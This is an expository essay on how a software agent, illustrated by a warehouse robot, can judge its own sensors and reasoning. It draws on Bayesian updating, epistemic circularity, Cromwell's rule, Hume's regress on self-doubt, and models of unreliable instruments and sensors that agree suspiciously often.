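# Whether a software agent can be certain of its own reliability, and what proofs of correctness leave open

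## The question and the ideas it rests on

A software agent is a program that takes in information about its surroundings, draws conclusions and acts on them. All its beliefs come through its own parts, such as sensors, stored records and inference routines. Any of these parts can fail, and an agent that plans sensibly has to allow for that. But it has nothing else to check them with. Philosophers have worried about the human version of this problem for centuries, and engineers face it whenever a machine has to judge its own equipment. The question is how an agent that reasons by probability should judge its own perception and reasoning, and whether it could ever be certain of them.

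An imaginary warehouse robot will serve as the example throughout. It carries crates of bottles from the shelves to a loading dock. It has a camera, software that labels each crate "complete" or "incomplete" from a picture, and a weight sensor in its lifting fork. Its memory holds a map of the aisles and a list of what each crate should contain, and a planning program works out its routes. Engineers have formally verified the planning program, which means roughly that they have proved mathematically that it meets their written specification. The robot could reasonably wonder how often the camera software overlooks a missing bottle, whether the weight sensor has drifted since it was last tested, and whether the proof means that the routes, at least, are beyond doubt.

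### Faculties and reliability

A *faculty*, or module, is a part of an agent that produces beliefs. In *Epistemic Circularity*, the philosopher William Alston (1986) used "source of belief" for much the same thing, meaning a settled habit of responding to a certain kind of input with a certain kind of belief. For example, when it looks to someone as if there is a tree ahead, that person comes to believe there is one. The robot's camera and software make up a faculty in this sense, since they take in a picture and output "incomplete".

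On Alston's account, a faculty is reliable if it tends to yield true beliefs in the sorts of situation in which it normally works. A good past record is strong evidence of this tendency, but it is not the same thing. A reliable faculty doesn't have to work everywhere, so the robot's camera can be reliable even if it fails in thick smoke. Any figure for reliability therefore needs to specify the conditions it covers. These can be drawn broadly or narrowly, and the camera might do well across the warehouse but badly with clear glass under the lamps of aisle 9. Alston noticed this difficulty and set it aside because his argument did not depend on it, but an engineer has to choose which conditions to use.

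The proportion of outputs that are correct is a poor measure of reliability. Suppose that 40 crates in every 1,000 lack a bottle. The camera software flags 38 of those 40, but it also wrongly flags 48 of the 960 complete ones. It is right about 950 crates in 1,000, which is fewer than the 960 a program would get right by outputting "complete" every time without examining anything.

Two rates describe the camera software's performance better than a single number. The *true-positive rate* is the share of incomplete crates that the software flags, here 38 out of 40, or 0.95. The *false-positive rate* is the share of complete crates that it flags, here 48 out of 960, or 0.05. The useless program scores zero on both. For diagnostic tests in medicine, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) calls the true-positive rate sensitivity and defines specificity as the share of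 healthy patients who test negative, which is one minus the false-positive rate.

### Credence and Bayes' rule

A *credence* is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out the two rules that most writers in this tradition accept. The first is that credences should behave like probabilities. No credence should be negative, the credences in all the separate possibilities should add up to 1, and the credence in any claim should equal the sum of the credences in the possibilities where it is true.

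One argument for this rule concerns betting. Suppose that the robot had credence 0.75 that a crate is complete and 0.30 that it is not. By its own lights, $75 would be a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the crate is complete, and $30 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if it is not. If it buys both it has spent $105, and it collects $100 whatever the crate holds. (Some philosophers object that losing money is a practical fault and not a fault in one's beliefs. They argue for the same rule from accuracy instead.)

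The second rule covers learning. When new evidence comes in, the agent drops its credence in every possibility that the evidence excludes to zero, and scales up the rest by a common factor until they again add up to 1. Bayes' rule, which takes its name from the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, turns this into a formula. Write *H* for a hypothesis, *E* for the evidence, and *P*(*H* | *E*) for the credence in *H* once *E* is known:

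$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(H)\,P(E \mid H)}{P(H)\,P(E \mid H) + P(\text{not-}H)\,P(E \mid \text{not-}H)}$$

Let *H* be "this crate is incomplete" and *E* be "the camera software outputs 'incomplete'". Before the robot examines the crate, its credence in *H* is 0.04, because 40 crates in 1,000 are incomplete. *P*(*E* | *H*) is the true-positive rate and *P*(*E* | not-*H*) is the false-positive rate. So:

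$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{0.04 \times 0.95}{0.04 \times 0.95 + 0.96 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.038}{0.086} \approx 0.44$$

The flagged crate is still more likely than not to be complete, even though the camera software catches 95% of incomplete crates. Out of 1,000 crates, the software flags 86, and only 38 of those lack a bottle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayes' Theorem* gives a similar example. If 3% of people use heroin, and a test correctly identifies 95% of users and 90% of non-users, someone who tests positive has only a 0.227 probability of being a user.

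A second faculty can help. The calculation is easiest in odds, meaning the credence in *H* divided by the credence in not-*H*. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its true-positive rate over its false-positive rate. The robot starts at 1 to 24, and the camera's output multiplies this by 0.95/0.05, or 19, to give 19 to 24. If the weight sensor registers 90% of incomplete crates and 3% of complete ones as light, and it registers this crate as light, the odds rise another thirtyfold to nearly 24 to 1, which is a credence of about 0.96. This assumes that the two devices err independently. If one fault, such as a dip in the power supply, can spoil both readings together, the second reading is weaker evidence than this calculation implies.

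All of these results depend on the reliability figures for the faculties. If dust on the lens raises the false-positive rate to 0.20, the same output of "incomplete" from the camera software, for the same crate, supports a credence of only 0.17 instead of 0.44. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* compares beliefs to thermometer readings, which people trust only as far as they think the thermometer is reliable, and says that people can treat their own beliefs the same way.

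*Certainty*, from here on, means a credence of exactly 1. If *P*(*H*) is 1, then *P*(not-*H*) is 0, so the second term under the line is 0 and the fraction equals 1 whatever the evidence was (provided the agent gave that evidence some probability beforehand; otherwise the formula has no value). *Near-certainty* is a very high credence below 1, and evidence can lower it. If an agent has credence 0.999999 in a claim and then gets evidence ten million times likelier if the claim is false, its credence falls to about 0.09. A robot that was certain that its camera software never errs could not lower its credence in this way. Each time the weight sensor disagreed with the camera, the robot would have to conclude that the weight sensor was wrong.

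### Doubting a belief and doubting its source

Self-doubt can be mild or drastic. Socrates illustrates the mild form in Plato's *Apology*, where he tells the court how he questioned a politician with a reputation for wisdom. He decided that neither of them knew anything fine and good, but that only the politician thought he did. Socrates doubted particular answers, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, he remained confident in the tools he used to look for better ones. He could be sure that he did not know what virtue was, remain confident that it was good for the soul, and keep asking people about it.

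In *Meditation I* (1641), Descartes set out to rid himself of the false opinions he had picked up since childhood. Examining them one by one would have been "truly an endless labor", so he questioned the principles they rested on. Nearly everything he believed had come through the senses, which had sometimes misled him, and he thought it imprudent to place absolute confidence in anything that had deceived him even once. He could also find no certain mark to separate waking from dreaming. In the end he doubted even arithmetic, since an all-powerful being might have made him so that he went wrong every time he added two and three. For readers who do not believe in such a being, he argued that the less powerful the cause that produced him, the more likely it is to have made him imperfect enough to be always wrong. The same argument gives a software agent reason to doubt itself without imagining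 a deceiving demon, because ordinary engineers working to a deadline could have made it unreliable.

The robot can doubt a single belief, or it can doubt the camera that many of its beliefs came from. Suppose its memory places crate 212 in aisle 4, but it arrives to find a gap on the shelf. It lowers its credence in that one record and looks elsewhere, using the same camera and the same map. Suppose instead that it learns from a maintenance bulletin that a bad update has been making the camera software mislabel crates since March. Every belief that came through the camera since then loses support at once, as does every record the robot stored because of such a belief, even though the bulletin refutes none of them in particular. In terms of Bayes' rule, the gap on the shelf is evidence against a single hypothesis. The bulletin changes the true-positive and false-positive rates that the robot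 uses in every calculation involving the camera.

Descartes responded to this sort of doubt by setting aside all his beliefs at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes' Epistemology* (1997) quotes a passage in which he compares himself to someone who suspects rot in a basket of apples, tips them all out and puts back only the sound ones. He used this method only for theory, and allowed that a man who starved because he could not be certain his food was free of poison would rightly count as insane. The robot has deliveries to make and cannot set aside all its beliefs, but it can hold a suspect belief at a lower credence, an option the method of doubt did not offer.

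### Testing the faculties with the faculties

To lower a credence by the right amount, the robot needs the camera's two rates. It could estimate them by running 1,000 crates past the camera and comparing each output with the truth, but it needs another source for the truth. The weight sensor could provide it, if that sensor is reliable. The robot could check the sensor with test weights, but it would read their stamped values with the camera. It also needs memory to store the results and an inference program to count them. An engineer could open the crates by hand and send in the correct tally, but the robot would still need a receiver to get the tally and a program to interpret it. Any test of an agent's faculties therefore uses the agent's faculties, which is the simplest form of the circularity problem.

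Alston illustrates the same point with a goldfinch outside a kitchen window. One person looks and believes the bird is there. Anyone who wants to check that belief also has to look, whether at the bird, at photographs from a camera, or at the output of an instrument that reads the photographs. Indirect arguments for trusting the senses rely on them too. Beliefs from the senses lead to successful predictions, and different observers mostly agree, but we find out whether a prediction came true by looking, and whether others agree by listening to them.

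Alston called this *epistemic* circularity ("epistemic" means having to do with knowledge) and distinguished it from the cruder logical kind, in which the conclusion is one of the premises. Here the conclusion need not be a premise. The premises are a list of cases in which somebody believed something on sight and was right. The argument is circular because whoever compiled the list relied on perception to do so. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* repeats a comparison by the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, who said that using reasoning to establish the reliability of reason is like trying to find out whether a man is honest by asking him.

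Alston defined a source of belief as *basic* if any otherwise convincing argument for its reliability has to use premises drawn from that source. He thought it plausible that perception, memory, introspection and reasoning are all basic. The robot's camera alone probably is not, because the weight sensor can reveal some of its mistakes. But the robot can't check all its faculties together against an outside source, because everything it learns comes through one of them. This doesn't show that the faculties are unreliable. A robot with a bad camera is in the same position as one with a good camera, since a faulty source can produce a record that makes it look reliable. Alston nonetheless held that a circular argument can justify its conclusion if the source is in fact reliable.

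He also left open the possibility that an argument from pure reason, with no premises from the senses, could show that the senses are reliable. Descartes had tried this, and the result was the best-known circular argument in philosophy. He argued, from premises that he perceived "clearly and distinctly", that a perfect God exists. A perfect God would not give him a faculty that misled him when he used it correctly, so whatever he perceives clearly and distinctly is true. Antoine Arnauld objected to this in the Fourth Objections, which Descartes printed with the *Meditations*. *The Cartesian Circle*, a selection from the *Objections and Replies*, reproduces the objection. Arnauld pointed out that we can be sure God exists only because we perceive it clearly and distinctly, so we would need to trust such perceptions before we had the proof that entitles us to trust them.

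Descartes replied that he had never needed God to guarantee what he was perceiving clearly at that moment. While he attends to a proof, he cannot help believing it. He needs the guarantee later, when he only remembers having found the steps clear. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, specialists mostly accept that this reply, or something close to it, saves him from arguing in a plain circle, but they disagree about how, and each reading has a problem. If the premises about God were immune to doubt from the start, it is hard to see why "two and three make five" was not. If they were merely irresistible while he attended to them, the doubt can return as soon as his attention wanders, and it can apply to the proof of God too.

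### Proofs about programs

The robot is in a similar position to Descartes with his remembered proof, because its memory holds only a note that its planning program passed verification. To verify the program, the engineers first wrote a *specification*, a statement in a precise formal language of what the program should do. For example, it might say that for every map and every order, the route never enters a square that the map marks as blocked. They then built a *formal proof* that a mathematical model of the program meets this specification. Each step of a formal proof follows from earlier steps, or from the stated axioms and definitions, by one of a fixed list of rules, so checking it takes no judgement, unlike checking a textbook proof. A small program called a *proof checker*, or kernel, accepts or rejects each step. The result covers all possible maps and orders, including the endless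 number that no one will ever test, but only as far as the specification, the model and the checker are right.

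## Whether any belief deserves probability one

An agent that expects to go on learning has a practical reason to avoid certainty, because no evidence can lower a credence of 1 by Bayes' rule. The same limit applies to the rule that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey devised for evidence the agent is unsure of, such as a smudged label. Under Jeffrey's rule, the agent's new credence in a hypothesis *H* is an average of the credence it would have if the evidence were true and the credence it would have if the evidence were false, weighted by how likely it now thinks the evidence is to be true. If *H* starts at 1, both of those credences are 1, and so is their average. In *A non-probabilist principle of higher-order reasoning*, the philosopher William Talbott (2016) concludes that no rule of this family can lower a credence of 1.

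It is just as hard to get up to 1 from below. In an essay on the website Read the Sequences, *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky shows this with *log odds*, which are the logarithm of the odds, here in decibels:

$$L = 10 \log_{10} \frac{P(H)}{1 - P(H)}$$

On this scale an agent adds up its evidence instead of multiplying. The warehouse robot starts at −13.8 decibels for "this crate is incomplete". The camera's output adds 12.8 and the light reading from the weight sensor adds 14.8, which leaves the robot at 13.8, or a credence of about 0.96. The scale also separates credences that look close together as probabilities. Moving from 0.9999 to 0.99999 takes 10 decibels of evidence, as much as moving from 0.5 to 0.91. A credence of 1 is at infinity. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* notes that no finite number of observations with finite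 probabilities will bring an agent to infinite certainty unless it began there.

The one exception would be if the weight sensor had a false-positive rate of exactly 0, because a single low reading would then make the robot certain that a bottle was missing. But no finite series of tests can establish a rate of exactly 0, so the robot would have to be certain about the sensor beforehand.

### Cromwell's rule

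Statisticians have a maxim that an event should be given probability 1 only if logic can demonstrate that it is true, and 0 only if logic can show that it is false. Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law* traces the maxim to a book by Dennis Lindley. It is named after Oliver Cromwell, who appealed to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to "think it possible you may be mistaken". How often a camera misses a bottle is a matter of fact, not logic, so the rule forbids the robot to be certain that its camera, or any other faculty, is reliable. Few people dispute this part of the rule, but the exemption for logic is disputed because it might seem to cover an agent's arithmetic.

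Yudkowsky (2008) argues in *Infinite Certainty* that nobody should be absolutely confident even that 2 + 2 = 4. He guesses that it is always and exactly true, but he could have hallucinated all his evidence for it, or be misremembering it. On his account, 99.99% confidence in a claim implies that one could make 10,000 independent statements with equal confidence and be wrong about once. He thinks people might manage that for statements like 2 + 2 = 4, but not for ones like "53 is a prime number". Confidence of 99.9999% would require a million statements, which would take about a year at one every 20 seconds for 16 hours a day. No number of statements would be enough for 100%. He also quotes Rafal Smigrodski, who disliked the idea of assigning probability 1 to a claim because he could never undo it.

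### What probability theory needs

The rules of probability seem to require the probabilities of 0 and 1 that Yudkowsky forbids. An agent's credences in all the separate possibilities must add up to 1, so "this crate is complete or it is not" gets probability 1, and "this crate is complete and it is not" gets 0. Without these values, the robot could not calculate the denominator of Bayes' rule, which finds the probability of the evidence by adding up the case where *H* is true and the case where it is false. Log odds also depend on them, because the formula uses 1 − *P*(*H*) as the credence in not-*H*, which assumes that the two credences add up to 1.

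Yudkowsky admits that mathematicians would have to derive many theorems again. He points out that a die might land on its edge or be struck by a meteor, so even "some number from 1 to 6" is not certain. He says one could add a symbol for "all possibilities I haven't considered", but he would prefer a theory without one. His examples show that an agent's list of possibilities may be incomplete, which is a good reason to include "something else" on every list, but they don't show that the probabilities on a list with that entry should add up to less than 1.

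An agent that doubted everything might also be unable to function. One commenter on *Infinite Certainty* argued that probability theory depends on the law of non-contradiction (that a claim and its denial are not both true), so anyone who doubts the law cannot justifiably use probabilities to measure that doubt. Arithmetic raises the same difficulty. To update on the camera's output, the robot multiplies 0.04 by 0.95. If its credence that the product is 0.038 were 0.999, it would need to average over the other products it thought possible, which takes more multiplications, each open to doubt as well. It could also doubt whether its memory had returned the same 0.04 that it stored. If it had to assess every step before taking it, it could never start, because each assessment would itself take steps.

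This argument is weaker than it looks, because the robot's processor can multiply without the robot holding any belief about multiplication. At any moment an agent has to run some of its parts unchecked, but that doesn't commit it to a credence of 1 that they work, and it can stop relying on its processor if a technician reports a fault. Smigrodski similarly said that one could be less than certain of the mathematics behind Bayes' rule and still use the rule. The theory still has a gap, because its standard rules don't allow a credence of 0.999 in a correct multiplication.

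In *Advancing Certainty*, the pseudonymous writer komponisto (2010) raises a separate objection to the imagined runs of statements. He argues that they mislead because readers picture a tired person who is bound to slip up eventually. He suggests picturing instead a computer that processes data from thousands of cases and prints its verdicts in minutes. On his view, a probability measures the strength of the evidence, and doubt about one's model of the world needs reasons like any other belief, so it isn't enough to say that science has been wrong before. Lord Kelvin once calculated that evolution by natural selection was impossible, but we can find and avoid his mistake, which gives us less reason to doubt our own calculations because of his failure.

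Commenters replied that people run on "error-prone hardware". One argued that someone who makes one error in 100,000 calculations should not assign probabilities smaller than one in 100,000. The lottery is a counterexample. Most people could not make a million assorted claims with only one mistake, yet they can reasonably put their chance of winning at one in 100 million. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that they miscalculated the odds, and that the true chance would then be one in 10 million. Their overall probability of winning rises by only about 1%, because a mistake in the calculation does not make a win likely.

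*Advancing Certainty* makes a good case for extreme probabilities where the evidence supports them, but it does not defend probability 1. Its picture of the computer only partly fits a software agent. The robot's inference program doesn't get tired, but one bug could spoil a million verdicts at once, so a million similar successes are not independent tests.

### A rule for lowering certainty

Talbott would rather give up the rules of probability than keep certainty about logic. In one of his examples, two friends consider the trillionth decimal digit of π. Ian has read that all ten digits turn up about equally often in the first 1.2 trillion places, so he gives each a credence of 0.1. Dewey is certain, on a hunch, that the digit is 2. It is 2, and this follows from the axioms of mathematics, so anyone who is certain of the axioms and obeys the rules of probability must be certain of it too.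 By that standard Dewey's credence is rational and Ian's is not, but Talbott thinks the reverse is plainly true.

Talbott's alternative is the *metacognitive expected relative frequency* principle, or MERF. The agent sets aside its reasons for a belief and considers only the kind of process that produced it. It then estimates how often beliefs are true when that process produces them with that degree of confidence. If the estimate differs noticeably from the agent's credence, the agent has to change something, and in Talbott's examples it changes the credence. David calculates an 18% restaurant tip as $4.59 and is 99% confident. If his calculations of this kind have been right 95% of the time, he should lower his confidence to 95%. An exception applies when the agent has more specific information. If David also checked the tip on a calculator, and calculations he has checked are right 99%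 of the time, he can stay at 99%.

Unlike Bayes' rule, the principle can reduce a credence of 1. Talbott imagines Francis Crick and James Watson relying on 1,000 calculations about the structure of DNA and being certain of each one. They then learn that 1% of their colleagues' equally confident calculations were wrong, and they have no reason to think their own are more reliable. Their credence in each result falls from 1 to 0.99. If the errors are independent, their credence that all 1,000 are right falls from 1 to about 0.00004. Crick recalled Watson's view that "no good model ever accounted for all the facts", and this drop in credence would explain why a good scientist might throw out a piece of data that doesn't fit a model.

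Talbott extends this to logic. Prominent philosophers have argued for exceptions to the law of excluded middle, by which every claim is either true or not true, and Graham Priest has argued for exceptions to the law of non-contradiction. A reader with credence 0 in their theories would have no reason to open their books. Talbott thinks these philosophers' standing alone should lower a reader's credence in these laws to slightly below 1. He also puts his credence in his own theory, MERF, below one half, because most general principles in the history of epistemology have failed.

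The betting argument for the rules of probability is an obvious objection to Ian's credences, because they leave him open to a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. He would think $10 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the digit is 7, but the ticket is mathematically certain to pay nothing. Talbott accepts this but replies that Ian is not irrational by any human standard, and that he should just decline to bet with anyone who knows more digits of π than he does. Talbott answers the argument from accuracy in much the same way. Some set of credences is guaranteed to be more accurate than Ian's, but the proof that it exists does not show him which digit to favour.

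This is a fair defence of Ian, who could discover his loss only through a computation far beyond him. It would not excuse a robot with credence 0.75 that a crate is complete and 0.30 that it is not, since the robot could find that mistake by adding the two numbers. MERF also does not fully replace the rules it breaks. It detects a credence that is out of line with the agent's record but doesn't by itself settle what should change, and Talbott says that a full account of reasoning without certain logic is still needed. For now, he compares classical logic to Euclidean geometry, which is useful in ordinary applications but not literally true.

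### An agent's knowledge of its own state

If any matter of fact deserves certainty, it might be the agent's present state. One commenter on *Infinite Certainty* offered "There is some entity [even if only a simulation] that is having this thought", which is close to Descartes' "I am, I exist". A software agent might seem even better placed to be certain, since it can read its own memory. Suppose the robot stores a credence of 0.44 that a crate is incomplete, and a monitoring program reads that number and records "my credence is 0.44". The program doesn't use a camera, and nothing outside the robot could mislead it.

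The stored number and the monitor's record of it are separate physical things. A particle of radiation can make the record false by flipping a bit in either one or disturbing the signal between them. The robot could keep three copies and go with the majority, which would make an error much rarer but still possible.

A defender of certainty could narrow the claim to one that cannot be false when someone makes it, but even that claim deserves only near-certainty, because a credence of exactly 1 would also require infallible reasoning about it. "This record exists" is true whenever the robot has such a record, but the robot still has to infer that the claim guarantees its own truth, and a fault could affect the program it uses to do so. As another commenter pointed out, a brain can make a mistake while insisting that it cannot be making one. Even if the robot could be certain that the record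 exists, it would learn nothing about its camera.

The ordinary form of Bayes' rule treats one fact about the agent's state as certain. Once the robot has updated on "the camera output 'incomplete'", its credence that the camera did so is 1. Jeffrey's rule avoids this and barely changes the result. If the robot is only 99.9% sure that it has read the camera's output correctly, its credence that the crate is incomplete is 0.4414 instead of 0.4419. But the 99.9% is another estimate by one of the robot's programs, and the robot could doubt that as well.

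### Hume's regress

David Hume argued in *Of scepticism with regard to reason* (1739) that doubts about our own reasoning, if we followed them through, would lead to "a total extinction of belief and evidence". He began with mathematics, whose rules are certain but are applied by people who make mistakes. A mathematician grows more confident in a new proof each time he goes over it, and again when his friends approve. Hume took this as a sign that the confidence was only ever a matter of probability. We should therefore correct each judgement by considering how often our reasoning has failed before, but that correction is also a judgement and needs correcting in turn. He thought that this series of doubts was endless and that each one must take away some of our confidence.

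He did not think this happened to anyone. He thought that nature makes us judge as it makes us breathe, and that after a step or two the doubts become too strained to have much effect. A program has no such protection and could go on computing corrections for as long as it had power, so it matters whether the argument is sound.

Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2020), in *Till at last there remain nothing*, say that it isn't. Their example is Maurice, who adds up the numbers from 1 to 1,000 by hand and gets 500,500. Earlier commentators had mostly represented his doubts as a string of probabilities multiplied together, which normally shrinks towards zero. This leaves out the chance that a judgement is right even though the one above it is unsound. Maurice might, for instance, have made two mistakes that cancel out. If *A* is the judgement and *B* is the claim that the level above is sound, the correct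 formula has two terms:

$$P(A) = P(A \mid B)\,P(B) + P(A \mid \text{not-}B)\,P(\text{not-}B)$$

Suppose that at every level a judgement has probability 0.99 of being right when the level above is sound, and 0.5 when it is not. If the agent stops after one level and takes the level above for granted, its credence is 0.99. With two levels it is 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.9851, and with three it is about 0.9827. The falls get smaller each time. Writing *a* for the first figure and *b* for the second, endless levels lead to the credence that the formula leaves unchanged:

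$$x = ax + b(1 - x), \quad \text{so} \quad x = \frac{b}{1 - a + b} = \frac{0.5}{0.51} \approx 0.98$$

The table keeps *a* at 0.99 and varies *b*.

| Chance of being right when the level above is unsound (*b*) | 1 level | 2 levels | 10 levels | 100 levels | Endless levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.990 | 0.985 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.980 | 0.909 | 0.566 | 0.500 |
| 0 | 0.990 | 0.980 | 0.904 | 0.366 | 0 |

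With these fixed figures, belief falls to zero only if *b* is 0, meaning that a judgement is always wrong when the level above it is unsound. Otherwise, according to Atkinson and Peijnenburg, the influence of the higher doubts fades away. In the top row, each extra level has 0.49 times the effect of the one before, so the tenth has less than a five-hundredth of the first one's effect. More doubt can even raise a credence. In another of their examples, with figures of 0.8 and 0.3 and a credence of 0.5 at the top level, Maurice's credence rises from 0.55 towards 0.6 as levels are added.

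In *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, the philosopher Peter Millican argues instead that Hume's "nothing" means indifference, which is zero on Hume's scale of belief and 0.5 on the modern one. The middle row of the table ends at 0.5. That row is implausible for a yes-or-no question, because a judgement with unsound backing would have to be wrong 99 times in 100, which is worse than tossing a coin. It is more plausible for a question with many possible answers, since a broken method of addition would seldom give 500,500. Atkinson and Peijnenburg's formula therefore shows that confidence need not collapse, but the amount that remains depends on how much a failure at one level reduces the reliability of the level below.

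Millican mainly objects that reason doesn't oblige anyone to start the regress. He imagines solving a quadratic equation with $1,000 at stake. If he has got 95% of such equations right, he should be willing to pay $50 to insure against a mistake. He would check the 95% against his records, and if they confirmed it, he would have no reason to be less confident. Thomas Reid had made the same point against Hume in the eighteenth century. Judging how reliable the 95% estimate is would help only if he also had a record of his past estimates of his own reliability. If those had regularly been 3 percentage points too high, for instance, he could lower this one to 92%.

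He adds that a program built to reflect in this way would soon run out of evidence. It could solve equations at one level and check the solutions by another method at the next, but to assess those checks it would need answers from outside, or it would be reusing the same methods. The robot can correct its camera's error rates with an engineer's tallies, and a log of earlier corrections might show that they tended to be too generous. Beyond that it has no data, so another level of doubt would only be a guess.

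## How an agent can estimate the reliability of its sensors

The calculations so far treated the error rates of the robot's camera as fixed and given. More often, an agent has to estimate a device's error rates while using it, so each output is evidence about both the crate and the camera. *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002) introduced what has become the standard model, and most later work either uses it or changes one of its assumptions.

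### A hidden variable for the instrument

The model starts with a hypothesis, which has prior credence *h*, and adds a second unknown, whether the instrument works, which has prior credence *r*. The instrument's report depends on both. In the simplest version a working instrument always reports the truth. A broken one is a randomizer, which gives a positive report with probability *a* whatever the truth is. After one positive report, Bayes' rule gives two results:

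$$P(H \mid \text{report}) = \frac{h\,(r + a(1-r))}{hr + a(1-r)} \qquad P(\text{works} \mid \text{report}) = \frac{hr}{hr + a(1-r)}$$

Suppose the robot has credence 0.9 that its camera works, and a broken camera would flag half of all crates. With 4% of crates incomplete, *h* is 0.04, *r* is 0.9 and *a* is 0.5. Overall, the camera has a 0.95 chance of flagging an incomplete crate and a 0.05 chance of flagging a complete one, as before, and a flagged crate again has a 0.44 chance of being incomplete. But a flag also lowers the robot's credence that the camera works from 0.9 to 0.42, because a working camera flags only 4% of crates and a broken one flags half. An output of "complete" would have raised that credence slightly, to 0.945.

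The hidden variable matters more when the robot photographs the same crate again and gets a second flag. In the model, the credence that the crate is incomplete rises only to 0.61, because a broken camera would make both flags uninformative. It would rise to 0.94 if the errors in the two photographs were independent, as they would be if the second flag came from a separate camera that was just as likely to be broken.

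Bovens and Hartmann prove that a second positive report from a separate instrument gives more support than a repeat from the first only if (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*) is less than one half. Here *r* is the robot's estimate of the chance that an instrument works, and *a* is the chance that a broken one gives a positive report. Suppose *r* is 0.2, *a* is 0.1, and the robot starts with a credence of 0.5 in the hypothesis. Two positive reports from one device raise that credence to 0.96, while one report from each of two such devices raises it to 0.92. The repeat gives more support in this case because a broken device would hardly ever give two positive reports, so the second report is good evidence that the device works.

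A second favourable report can lower the credence in a hypothesis. For example, a robot's camera checks a pallet that is equally likely to have come from a careless packer, who leaves 30% of crates short, or a careful one, who leaves 2% short. The camera has a 50% chance of working, and if broken it flags 80% of crates as short. The first flagged crate raises the robot's credence in the careless packer from 50% to 57%, but a second flagged crate lowers it to 53%. By then the robot has only 7% credence that the camera works, and this loss of trust in the camera outweighs the extra evidence about the packer.

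These results depend on how a broken instrument behaves. Osimani and Landes's *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis* compares the models philosophers have tried: a randomizer, a source that always gives the same answer, a source that leans one way but still responds a little to the truth, and a systematic liar. Claveau's *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (2013) found that the ordinary preference for separate sources returns when a broken source is biased instead of random, at least when the choice is between fully independent and fully dependent sources. A robot therefore needs some idea of how its camera fails as well as how often, since some faults, such as dust on the lens, don't produce random errors.

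### Two sensors that agree

Real sensors occasionally make mistakes even when they are working. In this example, the camera and the weight sensor each have a 0.9 chance of working. A working sensor is right 99% of the time, a broken one is right half the time, and the two fail independently. Half the crates are incomplete, which keeps the arithmetic simple. Both sensors examine one crate and agree.

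| Which sensors work | Prior | Chance that they agree | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.81 | 0.9802 | 0.7940 |
| Only one | 0.18 | 0.5 | 0.0900 |
| Neither | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.0050 |

Two working sensors agree if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability 0.99² + 0.01² = 0.9802. The products sum to 0.8890. The camera works in all of the first row and half of the second, so the robot's credence that it works is now (0.7940 + 0.0450)/0.8890, or about 0.944. A disagreement would have cut that credence to 0.55, a much larger change, because the robot already expected the sensors to agree.

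The sensors may also have a *shared fault*, a single cause that makes both unreliable. If there is a 1% chance that a defect in their common wiring makes them give identical outputs for every crate, whatever it holds, one agreement raises the credence in that fault only to 1.12%. The table covers a longer run in which the robot's sensors never disagree.

| Agreements in a row | Credence that both sensors work | Credence in the shared fault |
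|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.802 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.883 | 0.011 |
| 9 | 0.985 | 0.015 |
| 100 | 0.916 | 0.084 |
| 220 | 0.496 | 0.504 |
| 500 | 0.004 | 0.996 |

The first few agreements rule out the cases where one or both sensors are giving random readings. The robot's confidence that both sensors work peaks after nine agreements. Each further agreement lowers it, because two working sensors should disagree about once in every 50 crates, or four or five times in 220. After about 220 agreements in a row, the shared fault is more likely than two working sensors. A single disagreement at any point would rule out the shared fault, so an occasional disagreement is reassuring.

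The turning point depends heavily on how accurate a working sensor is. If its accuracy is 99.9% instead of 99%, the turning point comes after about 2,200 agreements. If working sensors were perfect, it would never come, since perfect sensors never disagree either. Bovens and Hartmann's model assumes that working instruments are perfect. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* criticises the model for leaving out both systematic bias and the random errors of good instruments, which means that consistent reports from one instrument never look suspicious.

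### Evidence that is too good to be true

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) works out the same effect for a single test run many times. Its first example is a Roman pot found in Britain but made in either Britain or Italy. A laboratory test for a trace element is positive for 70% of British pots and 30% of Italian ones. But 1% of pots from each country came from makers who added the element on purpose, and those test positive 90% of the time. If both origins are equally likely at the start, the probability that the pot is British rises to about 0.95 after five positive results, then falls to about 0.62 after 20. With more positive results it approaches one half, because the pot is then almost certainly a contaminated one, and contaminated pots from both countries test positive at the same rate.

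Police line-ups follow the same pattern. The paper takes its error rates from an experiment. When the culprit was present, 48% of witnesses failed to pick him out. When he was absent, 80% still picked somebody, which gives an innocent suspect in a line of six about a 13% chance of being picked. Suppose that 1% of line-ups are biased, perhaps because the suspect looks different from everyone else, and that witnesses at those line-ups pick him 90% of the time. No number of unanimous witnesses can then bring the probability of guilt to 95%. If only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, the probability of guilt peaks at five unanimous witnesses and is lower with ten than with three.

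The paper also finds a statistical defence for an old rule of Jewish law. The Sanhedrin, which tried capital cases with 23 judges, acquitted any defendant whom all 23 found guilty. With the paper's estimates for jury errors and a 1% chance of a biased trial, the probability of guilt after a unanimous guilty verdict is only about 0.59. The paper notes that the judges discussed cases with one another, so the exact figure means little, but the possibility of bias would still make a unanimous verdict weaker evidence of guilt.

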